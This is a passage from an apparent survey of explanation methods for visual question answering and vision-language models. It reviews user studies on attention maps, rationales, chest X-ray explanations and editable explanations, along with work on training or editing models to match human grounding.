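Reading an attention map and an error map together takes some skill, because the user has to decide which regions are relevant and then compare how brightly each map marks them. *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, a project page with 100 randomly chosen examples, advises that the model should ideally be wrong when the error map strongly highlights relevant regions. The model may be right if the error map marks those regions more weakly than the attention map does.

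According to XAITK, showing error maps with attention maps raised people's accuracy at predicting whether the model was correct only slightly, from 57% to 60%. The extra information came from a network trained specifically to predict failures, so either people extracted little of it from the map or there was little to extract. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer might do better with that network's prediction than with a picture of where the answer came from.

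Unlike an occlusion map, an error map shows what a second network used to predict failure, which may have nothing to do with how the VQA model arrived at "green". The second network could learn that the VQA model often gets questions about umbrellas wrong without having any information about how the lawn affected this answer.

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues also developed an automatic score for attention maps, so that developers need fewer user studies. When the model is right, the score is higher if the map matches the regions that people sharpened in VQA-HAT. When the model is wrong, the score is higher if the map highlights error-prone regions. The score tracks users' accuracy better than similarity to human attention does, which fits the formula above, since a map can help only if it looks different for right and wrong answers. But tuning maps to this score would train them to signal correctness,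 and such maps could help users without showing what the answer depended on.

The opposite inference, that a map on an unexpected region means a wrong answer, is also unsafe, as the clay-court example from Shen showed.

### Answers that must come from the highlighted region

The inference from a good location to a right answer is safer if the model has to take its answer from the highlighted place. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* describes a system of this kind, CoExVQA, which answers questions about scanned documents. It works in three steps:

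1. It computes a heatmap of the parts of the page that are relevant to the question.
2. It uses the heatmap to predict a box around the answer.
3. It crops the page to that box, enlarges the crop, encodes it again and writes the answer from the crop.

Text outside the box can influence where the system puts the box, but the final step doesn't receive that text. The box therefore has a guaranteed role in producing the answer, as the named concepts do in a concept bottleneck, but it doesn't show why the system chose that part of the page.

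In CoExVQA, the box's location is also a good sign of correctness. The box covered an average of 70% of the true answer's area when the model answered correctly, compared with 13% when it answered incorrectly. Checking whether the box is on the right line of the document can therefore help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

In the user evaluation, 17 participants assessed 204 examples in total. In one part, they judged whether the explanation supported the system's answer. In another, they tried to answer the question from the visual explanation alone.

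| Measured performance | System's answer was correct | System's answer was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Participants judged the answer correctly | 88% | 91% |
| Participants found the correct answer from the explanation alone | 88% | 15% |

The 15% is a good result for the explanation because, when the system was wrong, the highlighted evidence usually didn't contain the right answer. A user who tried to confirm the system's answer from that evidence would notice something was missing.

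Participants also gave their opinions on a seven-point scale. On average, they gave 6 to the statement that the box helped them verify answers, 5.47 to the statement that the explanations helped them decide when to trust the system, and 5.76 to the statement that they would double-check an answer even if the evidence looked strong. The last rating reflects what people expect to do, and people with many invoices to process may check less than they expect.

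The results may not carry over to photographs. The answer to a document question is usually printed on the page, so a participant can read "Vanderbilt University" inside the box and compare it with the system's answer. A photograph of an umbrella has no printed word for the umbrella's colour, and many questions about photographs concern a relation between objects or the whole scene, which a small box can't show.

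Restricting the system to the box also lowers accuracy. On the larger of two datasets, CoExVQA answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for an unrestricted model. On the smaller one, CoExVQA scored 0.43 and the unrestricted model 0.77 on a measure of how closely the answer's text matches the correct text. Part of the difference may come from resolution, because the unrestricted model divided each page into eight times as many patches.

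### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

*The Illusion of Competence* tested whether rationales help people notice a specific defect. It used models trained on colour pictures and gave them some pictures in greyscale, as if a camera had broken. Participants always saw the colour version and didn't know about the change. A good explanation should have helped them work out that the model couldn't see colour.

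The experiment used photographs from VQA-X and computer-generated scenes of simple shapes from the CLEVR-X dataset. NLX-GPT, which writes the answer and the reason as one string, answered questions about both. PJ-X also answered questions about the photographs, and Uni-NLX, a relative of NLX-GPT, about the generated scenes. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly when the image was in colour and incorrectly when it was in greyscale, so they could attribute each wrong answer to the missing colour.

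They recruited 160 people with normal colour vision. Half saw the picture, the question and the answer, and the other half also saw the rationale. Each person judged 32 items, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the system recognises colours, shapes and materials, understands the scene, and is competent overall. These are the average ratings for NLX-GPT when it had received greyscale pictures and answered wrongly:

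| Ability | Photographs, answer only | Photographs, with rationale | Generated scenes, answer only | Generated scenes, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.73 | 2.36 | 1.69 | 1.93 |
| Shapes | 2.23 | 2.70 | 2.08 | 2.95 |
| Materials | 1.71 | 2.32 | 1.94 | 2.62 |
| General scene | 1.87 | 2.29 | 1.97 | 2.61 |
| Overall competence | 1.64 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 2.13 |

Every rating rose, including the one for colour, which the researchers had expected to fall or stay the same. The other two models showed the same pattern.

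One example suggests why it rose. Given a greyscale park scene and the question "What season is it?", NLX-GPT answered "fall" and explained that the trees are green and the grass is dry. The model had no colour information, so it must have written "green" because trees usually are. A participant who saw green trees in the colour version could not tell that the word wasn't based on the image's colours.

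Some of the other increases may be reasonable. A greyscale picture still shows shapes, and a rationale that correctly mentions trees is evidence that the model recognised them. A participant who saw only the wrong answer "fall" would not have had that evidence. The colour rating is the only one the design shows to be mistaken.

With photographs, the rationale narrowed the gap between the colour rating and the average of the ratings for shapes, materials and scene, from 0.21 to 0.08. With generated scenes, it widened the gap from 0.31 to 0.80, so participants singled out colour more clearly when they had a rationale. The pattern was the same but weaker for the other two models. The questions may explain the difference, because 59 of the 64 questions about generated scenes mentioned colour, compared with three of the 64 about photographs. Rationales may therefore help people find a defect when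 the question already directs them to it.

The rationales did not persuade people that wrong answers were right. Participants accepted 7.7% of wrong answers without rationales and 6.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. They could see the picture, so they knew the answer was wrong, but they still thought better of the system when it gave a rationale. That could matter later, when the same user relies on the system for a picture that is harder to check.

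In *The Illusion of Competence*, rationales made right and wrong answers look more alike when the models received colour photographs. The difference in competence rating between them shrank from 3.02 to 2.42 for NLX-GPT and from 2.90 to 1.83 for PJ-X. Rationales also lowered the rating for right answers, from 4.66 to 4.38 for NLX-GPT and from 4.50 to 3.71 for PJ-X, so these results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that explanations raise people's view of a system whether or not it performs well.

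The design has other limits:

- Each participant saw a mixture of systems, with and without colour, so nobody had the chance to learn how one system behaves over many questions.
- The defect was artificial, and a model trained without colour might write different rationales.
- An average of 2.36 is still below the middle of the scale, so most participants remained doubtful that the system could recognise colours.
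- The experiment tested models built for explanation, not general-purpose VLMs.

### Named features

Users may make the third inference, that the model used a feature named in the list, but this is a conjecture. The image-guessing and image-matching experiments measured how well people did the tasks with feature names and didn't measure how they interpreted those names.

The greyscale experiment provides some indirect support. The rationales named colours that the models had not detected, and people rated the models as better at recognising colours. But the colour names appeared in sentences presented as reasons, and the ratings for shapes and materials also rose, so the increase could have come from the fluency of the sentences rather than the colour words.

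People might also read a bare list more cautiously than a sentence, because "lawn, umbrella, person" contains no "because" and could be taken as a description of the photograph. The heading above the list would probably matter. "Objects detected" is accurate for a detector's output, while "Why the model said green" implies that the objects affected the answer.

A simple experiment could test whether people mistake the features a detector finds for the features the model used. Participants would see a feature list and the answer "green", then say whether the answer would change if the lawn were brown. Half would see a list from a detector, and half would see one ranked by the effect of removing each feature. If both groups predicted a change equally often, people would be making this mistake.

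### Judging an answer without the picture

The participants in the greyscale experiment also rated the rationales for fluency and for consistency with the picture. For NLX-GPT on photographs, the average fluency rating was 3.42 when the answer was wrong and 4.34 when it was right, while the average consistency rating was 1.85 when the answer was wrong and 4.53 when it was right. Consistency is therefore a much better cue to whether the answer is right, but users who can't see the picture, such as blind users, can judge only fluency.

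In a supplementary study, He and colleagues showed users in this position a question and a VLM's answer, then the rationale, and asked at each stage whether they believed the answer. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, 63% to 86% of responses were "unsure" before the rationale appeared, depending on the group, and 17% to 38% were afterwards. The rationale made people more willing to decide, but those who decided after seeing it were right only 55% to 64% of the time.

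The two scores He and colleagues add to a rationale are meant to supply some of what the user can't see. Visual fidelity is the share of the rationale's claims about the picture that a second VLM confirms. Contrastiveness is low when the rationale also supports other answers.

The two scores compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose the rationale for the umbrella is "The umbrella is green. It stands on a lawn, next to a person." The model that writes the checking questions has instructions to avoid any that merely verify the answer, so it may skip "Is the umbrella green?" The lawn and the person would both pass, so visual fidelity would be a perfect 1. However, the method hides the colour word before computing contrastiveness, and the remaining text supports "red" and "green" equally well. With those two options, contrastiveness would be about 0.5, and so would the product of the scores.

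In the main study, 30 people in each condition judged answers to 100 A-OKVQA questions, half of which the VLM had answered wrongly. Accuracy here excludes "unsure" responses.

| Shown with the rationale | Accuracy | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
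| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

Some of the product's 15.4-point reduction in false belief may come from people becoming more suspicious in general. In the row for random numbers, a meaningless score presented as the AI's confidence lowered false belief by 10 points because it made people more suspicious of everything, and they also rejected more of the right answers. The better evidence for the product is that accuracy rose while people rejected fewer right answers, which suspicion alone can't explain.

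Participants were more accurate when they saw short statements of what the second VLM could and couldn't confirm (68.6%) than when they saw a visual fidelity score (62.9%). For contrastiveness, they were slightly less accurate with a list of the other answers that the rationale supported (61.3%) than with the contrastiveness score (64.1%).

The scores' weak results with GPT-4o on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, may be partly due to how answers were marked. An annotator examined 20 GPT-4o answers that VizWiz marked as wrong but that had visual fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of them valid. For example, "downtown Toronto" was marked as wrong because the accepted answers were phrases like "tall buildings". The sample is small and contains only answers with high scores, so it can't show how well the scores would do with better marking.

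The scores still helped people with VizWiz questions in the user study. Participants believed 55.3% of wrong answers when they weren't shown visual fidelity, 44.7% when it was shown as a number and 42.0% when it was described in words. The participants were crowdworkers with university degrees, and the researchers hid the picture from them. He et al. call for extensive tests with blind and low-vision people, who have more experience judging descriptions they can't check.

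### Clinicians reading chest X-rays

Many users can see the image but find it hard to interpret. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

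Every participant judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, a sentence, or both. Kayser and colleagues told them that each condition used a different AI model, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. A text generator trained on radiology reports wrote the sentences. It received the classifier's prediction as an input so, like PJ-X, it could write a reason for a wrong answer.

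This task differs from VQA. Participants didn't ask a question, and the system proposed a finding from a short medical list. Participants also knew some facts about the patient. Above all, a junior doctor may be unable to tell whether a faint shadow is pneumonia, whereas an ordinary VQA user can easily see that an umbrella is red.

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only a sentence were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. People agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a sentence, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Sentences led to moderately more overreliance than maps did.

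The effect of an explanation also depended on how factually correct it was, which three radiologists rated separately from faithfulness. Accurate explanations helped when the AI's suggestion was right but did harm when it was wrong. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a relatively accurate sentence than when it came with no explanation. The map and sentence together worked best when the explanation's quality matched that of the advice, with participants' accuracy 7.1 points higher than with sentences alone and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone.

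A poor explanation of a wrong suggestion is useful because it helps users notice the mistake. Improving the text generator could therefore make overreliance worse, unless it improved explanations of right suggestions more than explanations of wrong ones.

Participants' preferences did not match these results. On average, they ranked sentences highest and maps lowest, below having no explanation. They also estimated that the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with sentences, although both used the same classifier.

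Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons and reported most p-values only as below 0.05, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. They also used only Grad-CAM maps, and a sharper kind of map might have influenced people more, whether by helping or misleading them.

### Format, quality and the chance to check

Only the study of clinicians isolates the effect of format, because it varied the explanation while keeping the classifier and task the same. It supports the view that people over-rely on wrong advice more when the explanation is text than when it is a map. The reason is less clear, because radiology sentences give the location, size and certainty of a finding and so contain more information than a map. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people may also respond to the assertive or humanlike tone of text.

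In any format, a more accurate or more convincing explanation helps users when the model's answer is right and hurts them when it is wrong, although Kayser and colleagues found a weaker effect for sentences than for maps. Explanations therefore help users when they are better for right answers than for wrong ones. CoExVQA achieves this difference by making the answer depend on the box, and He and colleagues achieve it by having a second model check the rationale.

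A misleading explanation seems to give users only a wrong impression of the model if they can check the image, but to lead them to a wrong decision if they can't.

| Users | Could they check the answer? | What happened when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the colour picture | Easily | They rejected about nine in ten wrong answers with or without a rationale, but a rationale raised their opinion of the model |
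| Clinicians | With difficulty | They made more mistakes with a sentence than with a map |
| People who couldn't see the picture | No | With only a rationale, they believed 60.7% of wrong answers |

This comparison is only suggestive, because the three studies also differ in their models, questions and participants. For instance, the greyscale experiment used obvious errors, which people would reject more readily than subtle ones.

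A single experiment could separate the effects of an explanation's format, its quality and how easily people can check it against the picture. It would use the same VQA model and questions throughout and give people a map, a rationale or neither. Half of them would see a clear picture and half a blurred one, in which they could still see where a map pointed but would find it hard to confirm a claim about colour. Independent ratings of each explanation would then show how much of any difference came from its quality.

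## Explanations that users can edit

A user who suspects that the lawn led the model to answer "green" can't act on that suspicion with a fixed salience map. With an editable map, the user could darken the lawn and have the model answer again. The EQUAS project moved towards editable explanations after its fixed ones brought only small gains.

### The limits of fixed explanations

Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the project's static explanations had a "limited but mostly positive effect". The explanations helped people estimate how competent a system was, but did little to help them predict whether it would get a particular example right.

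The project's handwritten global explanation had a similarly small effect. One of its rules was that the VQA model is almost always right when the answer is a sport, an animal or a location. About 200 crowdworkers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and about 200 others did the same with the explanation on screen. Prediction accuracy was 61.4% without the explanation and 63.9% with it, a statistically significant difference.

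The team's example of a limited benefit is an experiment on teaching people to tell bird species apart. It used an image classifier, not a VQA model. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, explained why the classifier chose one species over another by finding what would have changed its mind:

1. Take a photograph that the classifier assigns to one species and a second photograph that it assigns to another.
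2. Divide the classifier's internal features for each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid.
3. Try replacing each cell of the first grid with each cell of the second, and keep the swap that most raises the score of the second species.
4. Repeat until the classifier's answer changes.

The method needed 5.3 swaps on average for species with similar attributes. The user sees the first pair of regions, for example the two birds' beaks. The explanation is faithful in the sense that the swap changes the classifier's scores, but the mixture of features may not correspond to any real bird. The paired regions showed the same body part only 20% of the time, and in one example the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) later required both regions to show the same part.

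Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning took part in the teaching experiment. Each session covered two species, with nine training pictures and five test pictures. When students chose the wrong species in training, they received one of three kinds of feedback. After training, they took the test without help.

| Feedback after a mistake | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| Only that the choice was wrong | 71.09% |
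| Grad-CAM map | 74.29% |
| Paired regions | 78.77% |

Ferguson and colleagues give these figures and conclude that the paired regions taught people more effectively, but they leave out the significance tests. Goyal and colleagues report that the paired regions beat no explanation at a confidence level of 87%, and beat Grad-CAM at only 51%, so the experiment doesn't establish either advantage. In a follow-up, nine people who knew no machine learning also did better with paired regions (72.4%) than without explanations (61.7%), but this study was even smaller.

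Students could also have learned from parts of the bird outside the marked boxes. *SCOUT* (2020) repeated the design with those parts hidden and reports that its explanations can help non-experts learn. All of these experiments test what people learn about birds, not about the model.

According to Ferguson and colleagues, many other teams in the DARPA programme were getting better results when users interacted with explanations. The EQUAS team therefore let users edit explanations and changed its systems to act on the edits.

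### One edit, step by step

One of the team's experiments asked users to improve a detector for a new type of object, such as an aircraft, from a single example:

1. The system trains a linear classifier on the one example. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.
2. A heuristic picks five features and shows them to the user.
3. The user chooses the one that should count against a match.
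4. The system changes that feature's weight to the most negative weight in the classifier.
5. The edited classifier searches a collection of labelled images, and the researchers compare its F1 score with the original's. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of targets found, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the example shows an aircraft parked on grass, so the classifier has given "grass" a weight of 0.8. If the user chooses "grass", its weight drops to the most negative weight, −0.5, and any picture full of grass loses 1.3 points. The classifier reports a match above a score of 1. A different aircraft on grass that scored 1.4 drops to 0.1, which removes a false alarm. But a half-hidden aircraft of the right type, also on grass, drops from 2.2 to 0.9, so the classifier now misses it.

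Crowdworkers reading the explanation chose a feature that improved the detector 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But their mistakes in other trials lowered F1 so much that the average change was only 0.006, too little to make the edits worthwhile.

In a second version, users painted distinctive parts of the aircraft, such as a wing tip. The system then listed the images that matched best, and users marked regions in them as right or wrong. Some users improved the detector by marking only wrong regions, which the team hadn't intended. People who knew the system seemed to do better than crowdworkers, but Ferguson and colleagues describe this work as unfinished.

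They also claim that explanations become considerably more useful when people can edit or explore them. Their clearest supporting figure comes from a different task, in which a navigation system proposed five routes for an instruction and a person picked one. The score for following the instruction rose from 60.2% to 69.0%, while always picking the best route would have scored 84.6%. This sizeable gain came from the judgement of people who didn't edit anything or need to understand how the system worked.

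### Redrawing the attention map

Active attention, which Alipour and colleagues included in their failure-prediction study, applies editing to VQA directly. The user first sees the model's attention map, predicts whether the model will be right, and then sees its answer. Next, the user draws a new map. The model multiplies its features for each part of the image by the new map and answers again:

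v′ᵢ = mᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the feature vector for cell i of a 14 × 14 grid and mᵢ is the brightness the user has drawn there. The user tries to correct the answer if it was wrong, or change it if it was right.

In the umbrella photograph, a user might paint the umbrella with a brightness of 1 and everything else with 0. This removes the lawn's features, much as occlusion does. If the answer changes to "red", something outside the umbrella had contributed to "green". But the change doesn't show that the model now understands the question, because a model that ignores the word "umbrella" and names the main colour would also say "red", the only colour left.

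Fifteen people completed 1,021 trials with active attention. They were more confident in their first predictions than the other explanation groups, but their average prediction accuracy was lower. Alipour and colleagues suggest accuracy was lower because the edit changes only the image features, so users can't see how the question affects the answer, and because users could redraw the map only once per trial. Practice may also have mattered, since the group that saw the same maps without redrawing them completed 1,826 trials.

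Participants got better over time at predicting the answer that followed their own edit. Alipour and colleagues take the participants' higher confidence as a sign that interaction builds a better mental model, but since accuracy was lower, it could equally be overconfidence.

### Training a model to match human maps

Another approach is to collect people's maps in advance and train the model to agree with them. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues did this in *Taking a HINT* (2019) with the VQA-HAT maps, which cover about 6% of the VQA data. Ferguson and colleagues include the work in EQUAS as a case where people explain and the model learns.

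HINT stands for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning. It gives each region two scores. The human score is high if people sharpened the inside of the region more than the rest of the picture. The model's score α adds up the slopes of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. HINT then looks for pairs of regions that the two scores rank in opposite orders, and adds a penalty for each:

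L = Σ |α(r′) − α(r)| + λ L(task)

Suppose people ranked the umbrella above the lawn, but the model's scores for the correct answer "red" are 0.1 for the umbrella and 0.4 for the lawn. The pair adds the difference, 0.3, to the loss. The second term keeps the model answering questions while training changes how it ranks the regions.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73% on VQA-CP, the rearranged data in which answers common in training mislead the model. Training the attention weights to match people's maps did not raise accuracy, which was 39.37%. The later layers can make little or no use of what the attention selects. In the same model, attention had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with occlusion, compared with 0.48 for gradients.

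The maps also became slightly more like people's maps, with the correlation between them rising from −0.09 to 0.18. In a related test on image captions, people found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the original model in 33.1%. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model was now right for the right reasons.

### The same gain from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with regions that should have been useless. They tested HINT and self-critical reasoning (SCR), a related method by Wu and Mooney. These are the accuracies on VQA-CP:

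| Regions the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Those people marked | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Those people did not mark | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the kinds of region were not statistically significant. The HINT models trained on marked and unmarked regions were also either both right or both wrong on 89.7% of the questions.

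Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training only makes the model forget its language priors, which helps on VQA-CP because the priors are wrong there. As evidence, they report that HINT lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9%, and on the ordinary VQA data, where the priors are useful, from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on ordinary data, but they continued training on all the questions instead of only those with human maps.

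Shrestha and colleagues confirmed the argument with a method that uses no maps. They added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the data raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%.

The human maps had some effect on which regions influenced the model. For 29.76% of HINT's correct answers, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones, a higher share than for the versions trained on irrelevant or random regions. But accuracy was the same for all versions, so a better-looking map is no evidence of better reasoning, even when the model has also become more accurate. If training moved the bright spot from the lawn to the umbrella and the model began to answer "red", a user would naturally connect the two, but training on random regions might have corrected the answer just as well.

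*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such experiments were unfair to human guidance. Many questions were impossible to ground because the model's features lacked the relevant information. In one dataset, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by content left only 2.6. Cleaner guidance might therefore help more than Shrestha and colleagues found. This doesn't restore the original explanation of HINT's gain, because training with useless regions produced the same gain.

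A stricter way to test what an answer is based on is to edit the model's input. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) runs a model with all the objects in an image, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer passes if it stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. The umbrella model would fail if its answer was "green" for the whole picture and "red" for the umbrella alone.

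### What an edit can test

Users can edit a region of a salience map, a sentence in a rationale or a named concept in a list. An edit tests a causal claim if it changes only the thing named in the explanation and doesn't hint at the right answer. Otherwise, the model may just be responding to a new input.

| Format | An edit that tests a cause | An edit that mainly supplies new input |
|---|---|---|
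| Salience map | Remove the lawn's features, then remove an equal area elsewhere for comparison | Add a close-up of the umbrella |
| Rationale | Change a step that the model wrote before its answer | Add "the umbrella is red" to the prompt |
| Feature-name list | Set an internal "grass" feature to zero | Add "red umbrella" to a list that the model reads as text |

If the model changes its answer from "green" to "red" when given text stating that the umbrella is red, this shows that it can use a hint, but not why it first answered "green".

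Editing a detector's list of feature names, or a rationale generated after the answer, can change the answer only if the system feeds the edited text back in.

An edit can also be informative when it leaves the answer unchanged. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) edited pictures to change the correct count, such as the number of an animal's legs. Qwen-3B kept its old answer for 131 of the 138 pictures it had answered correctly before the edit, so those answers evidently did not depend on the count in the picture.

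### Editing attention and weights in VLMs

Recent experiments show that changing a VLM's attention can change its accuracy. *Tinted Frames* (2026) finds that questions that restrict the form of the answer draw the model's attention away from the relevant area of the image. Steering attention back towards the model's pattern for open-ended questions steadily improved accuracy. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits objects, attributes and relations in pictures to find which attention heads help or hinder the model, then rescales those heads. The modified models outperformed the originals, including on data not used to choose the heads.

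However, more attention to the image isn't always better. The edits in *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) took attention away from a sink, and in all four models more of that attention went to the image than to the question and answer options. But the size of the shift did not correspond to the improvement in accuracy. Gemma's attention to the image rose more than Qwen-3B's, but its accuracy rose less.

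*Keel* (2026) offers a parallel to the dispute over HINT. A frontier AI model diagnosed a smaller VLM and edited its weights. Strengthening one attention head by half raised accuracy by 7.81 points, and halving its strength lowered accuracy by the same amount. An equally large change to the neighbouring head made the model worse, so the effect was specific to that head. The best-supported interpretation was that the edit stopped the model from getting stuck in repetitive reasoning until it ran out of space to answer, although a user could easily assume that it had improved the model's vision.

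### Editing named concepts

A feature name must also correspond to something the model uses. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes cases where a VLM's image encoder had picked up the correct cue but the model didn't use it. A more direct prompt corrected the output, which shows that the information was available, although this changed the input rather than the explanation.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, go further by changing the concept inside the model. Their method translates internal states into words by estimating how a small change in each state would affect the model's final state. The top-ranked word is the concept most readable at that point. They then alter the part of the state associated with that concept and see what the model answers.

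These changes could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning, so the model was using the concepts that researchers could read from it. The effects were generally larger when the researchers represented each concept with a larger set of words instead of just its name. A user who edits only the entry "grass" might therefore change too little of what the model represents about grass, so an unchanged answer wouldn't prove that grass was irrelevant.

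In a concept bottleneck, the edited value feeds into the answer, but its label may be wrong. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that with enough concepts, even a layer with random weights can support accurate predictions. Changing the value labelled "grass" would then alter the answer without testing anything about grass.

### Correcting a model in words

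Written corrections produce the largest measured gains, partly because they can contain the answer. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies an image from a caption alone. Adding one concept typical of the correct class to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on images from the classes the system most often got wrong. The gain shows that the classifier uses the caption, but the person editing must already know the correct class.

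*ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lets users correct a VLM by explaining the right answer. The system stores the answer and each sentence of the explanation, along with the relevant parts of the picture. When a similar question comes up, it retrieves the closest entries and puts them before the question, without changing the model's weights.

The researchers tested four vision-language models on questions that each model had answered wrongly, using explanations that people had written for two existing datasets as corrections. With these corrections stored, the models answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly, much of which is unsurprising because the stored text states the answer. When only the reasons were stored, accuracy was 76% to 81%, which is better evidence that the explanations themselves helped.

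The corrections also carried over to new pictures. Qiu and colleagues found other pictures containing the facts that a model had failed to recognise. Accuracy on the original question was 92% to 99% for these pictures, compared with 33% to 54% without the corrections. When the researchers replaced half of the reasons with irrelevant sentences, one model's accuracy on questions about the facts in the explanations fell from 87% to 77%, so the content of the reasons mattered.

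There was a cost, because 5% to 15% of the models' correct answers to unrelated questions changed.
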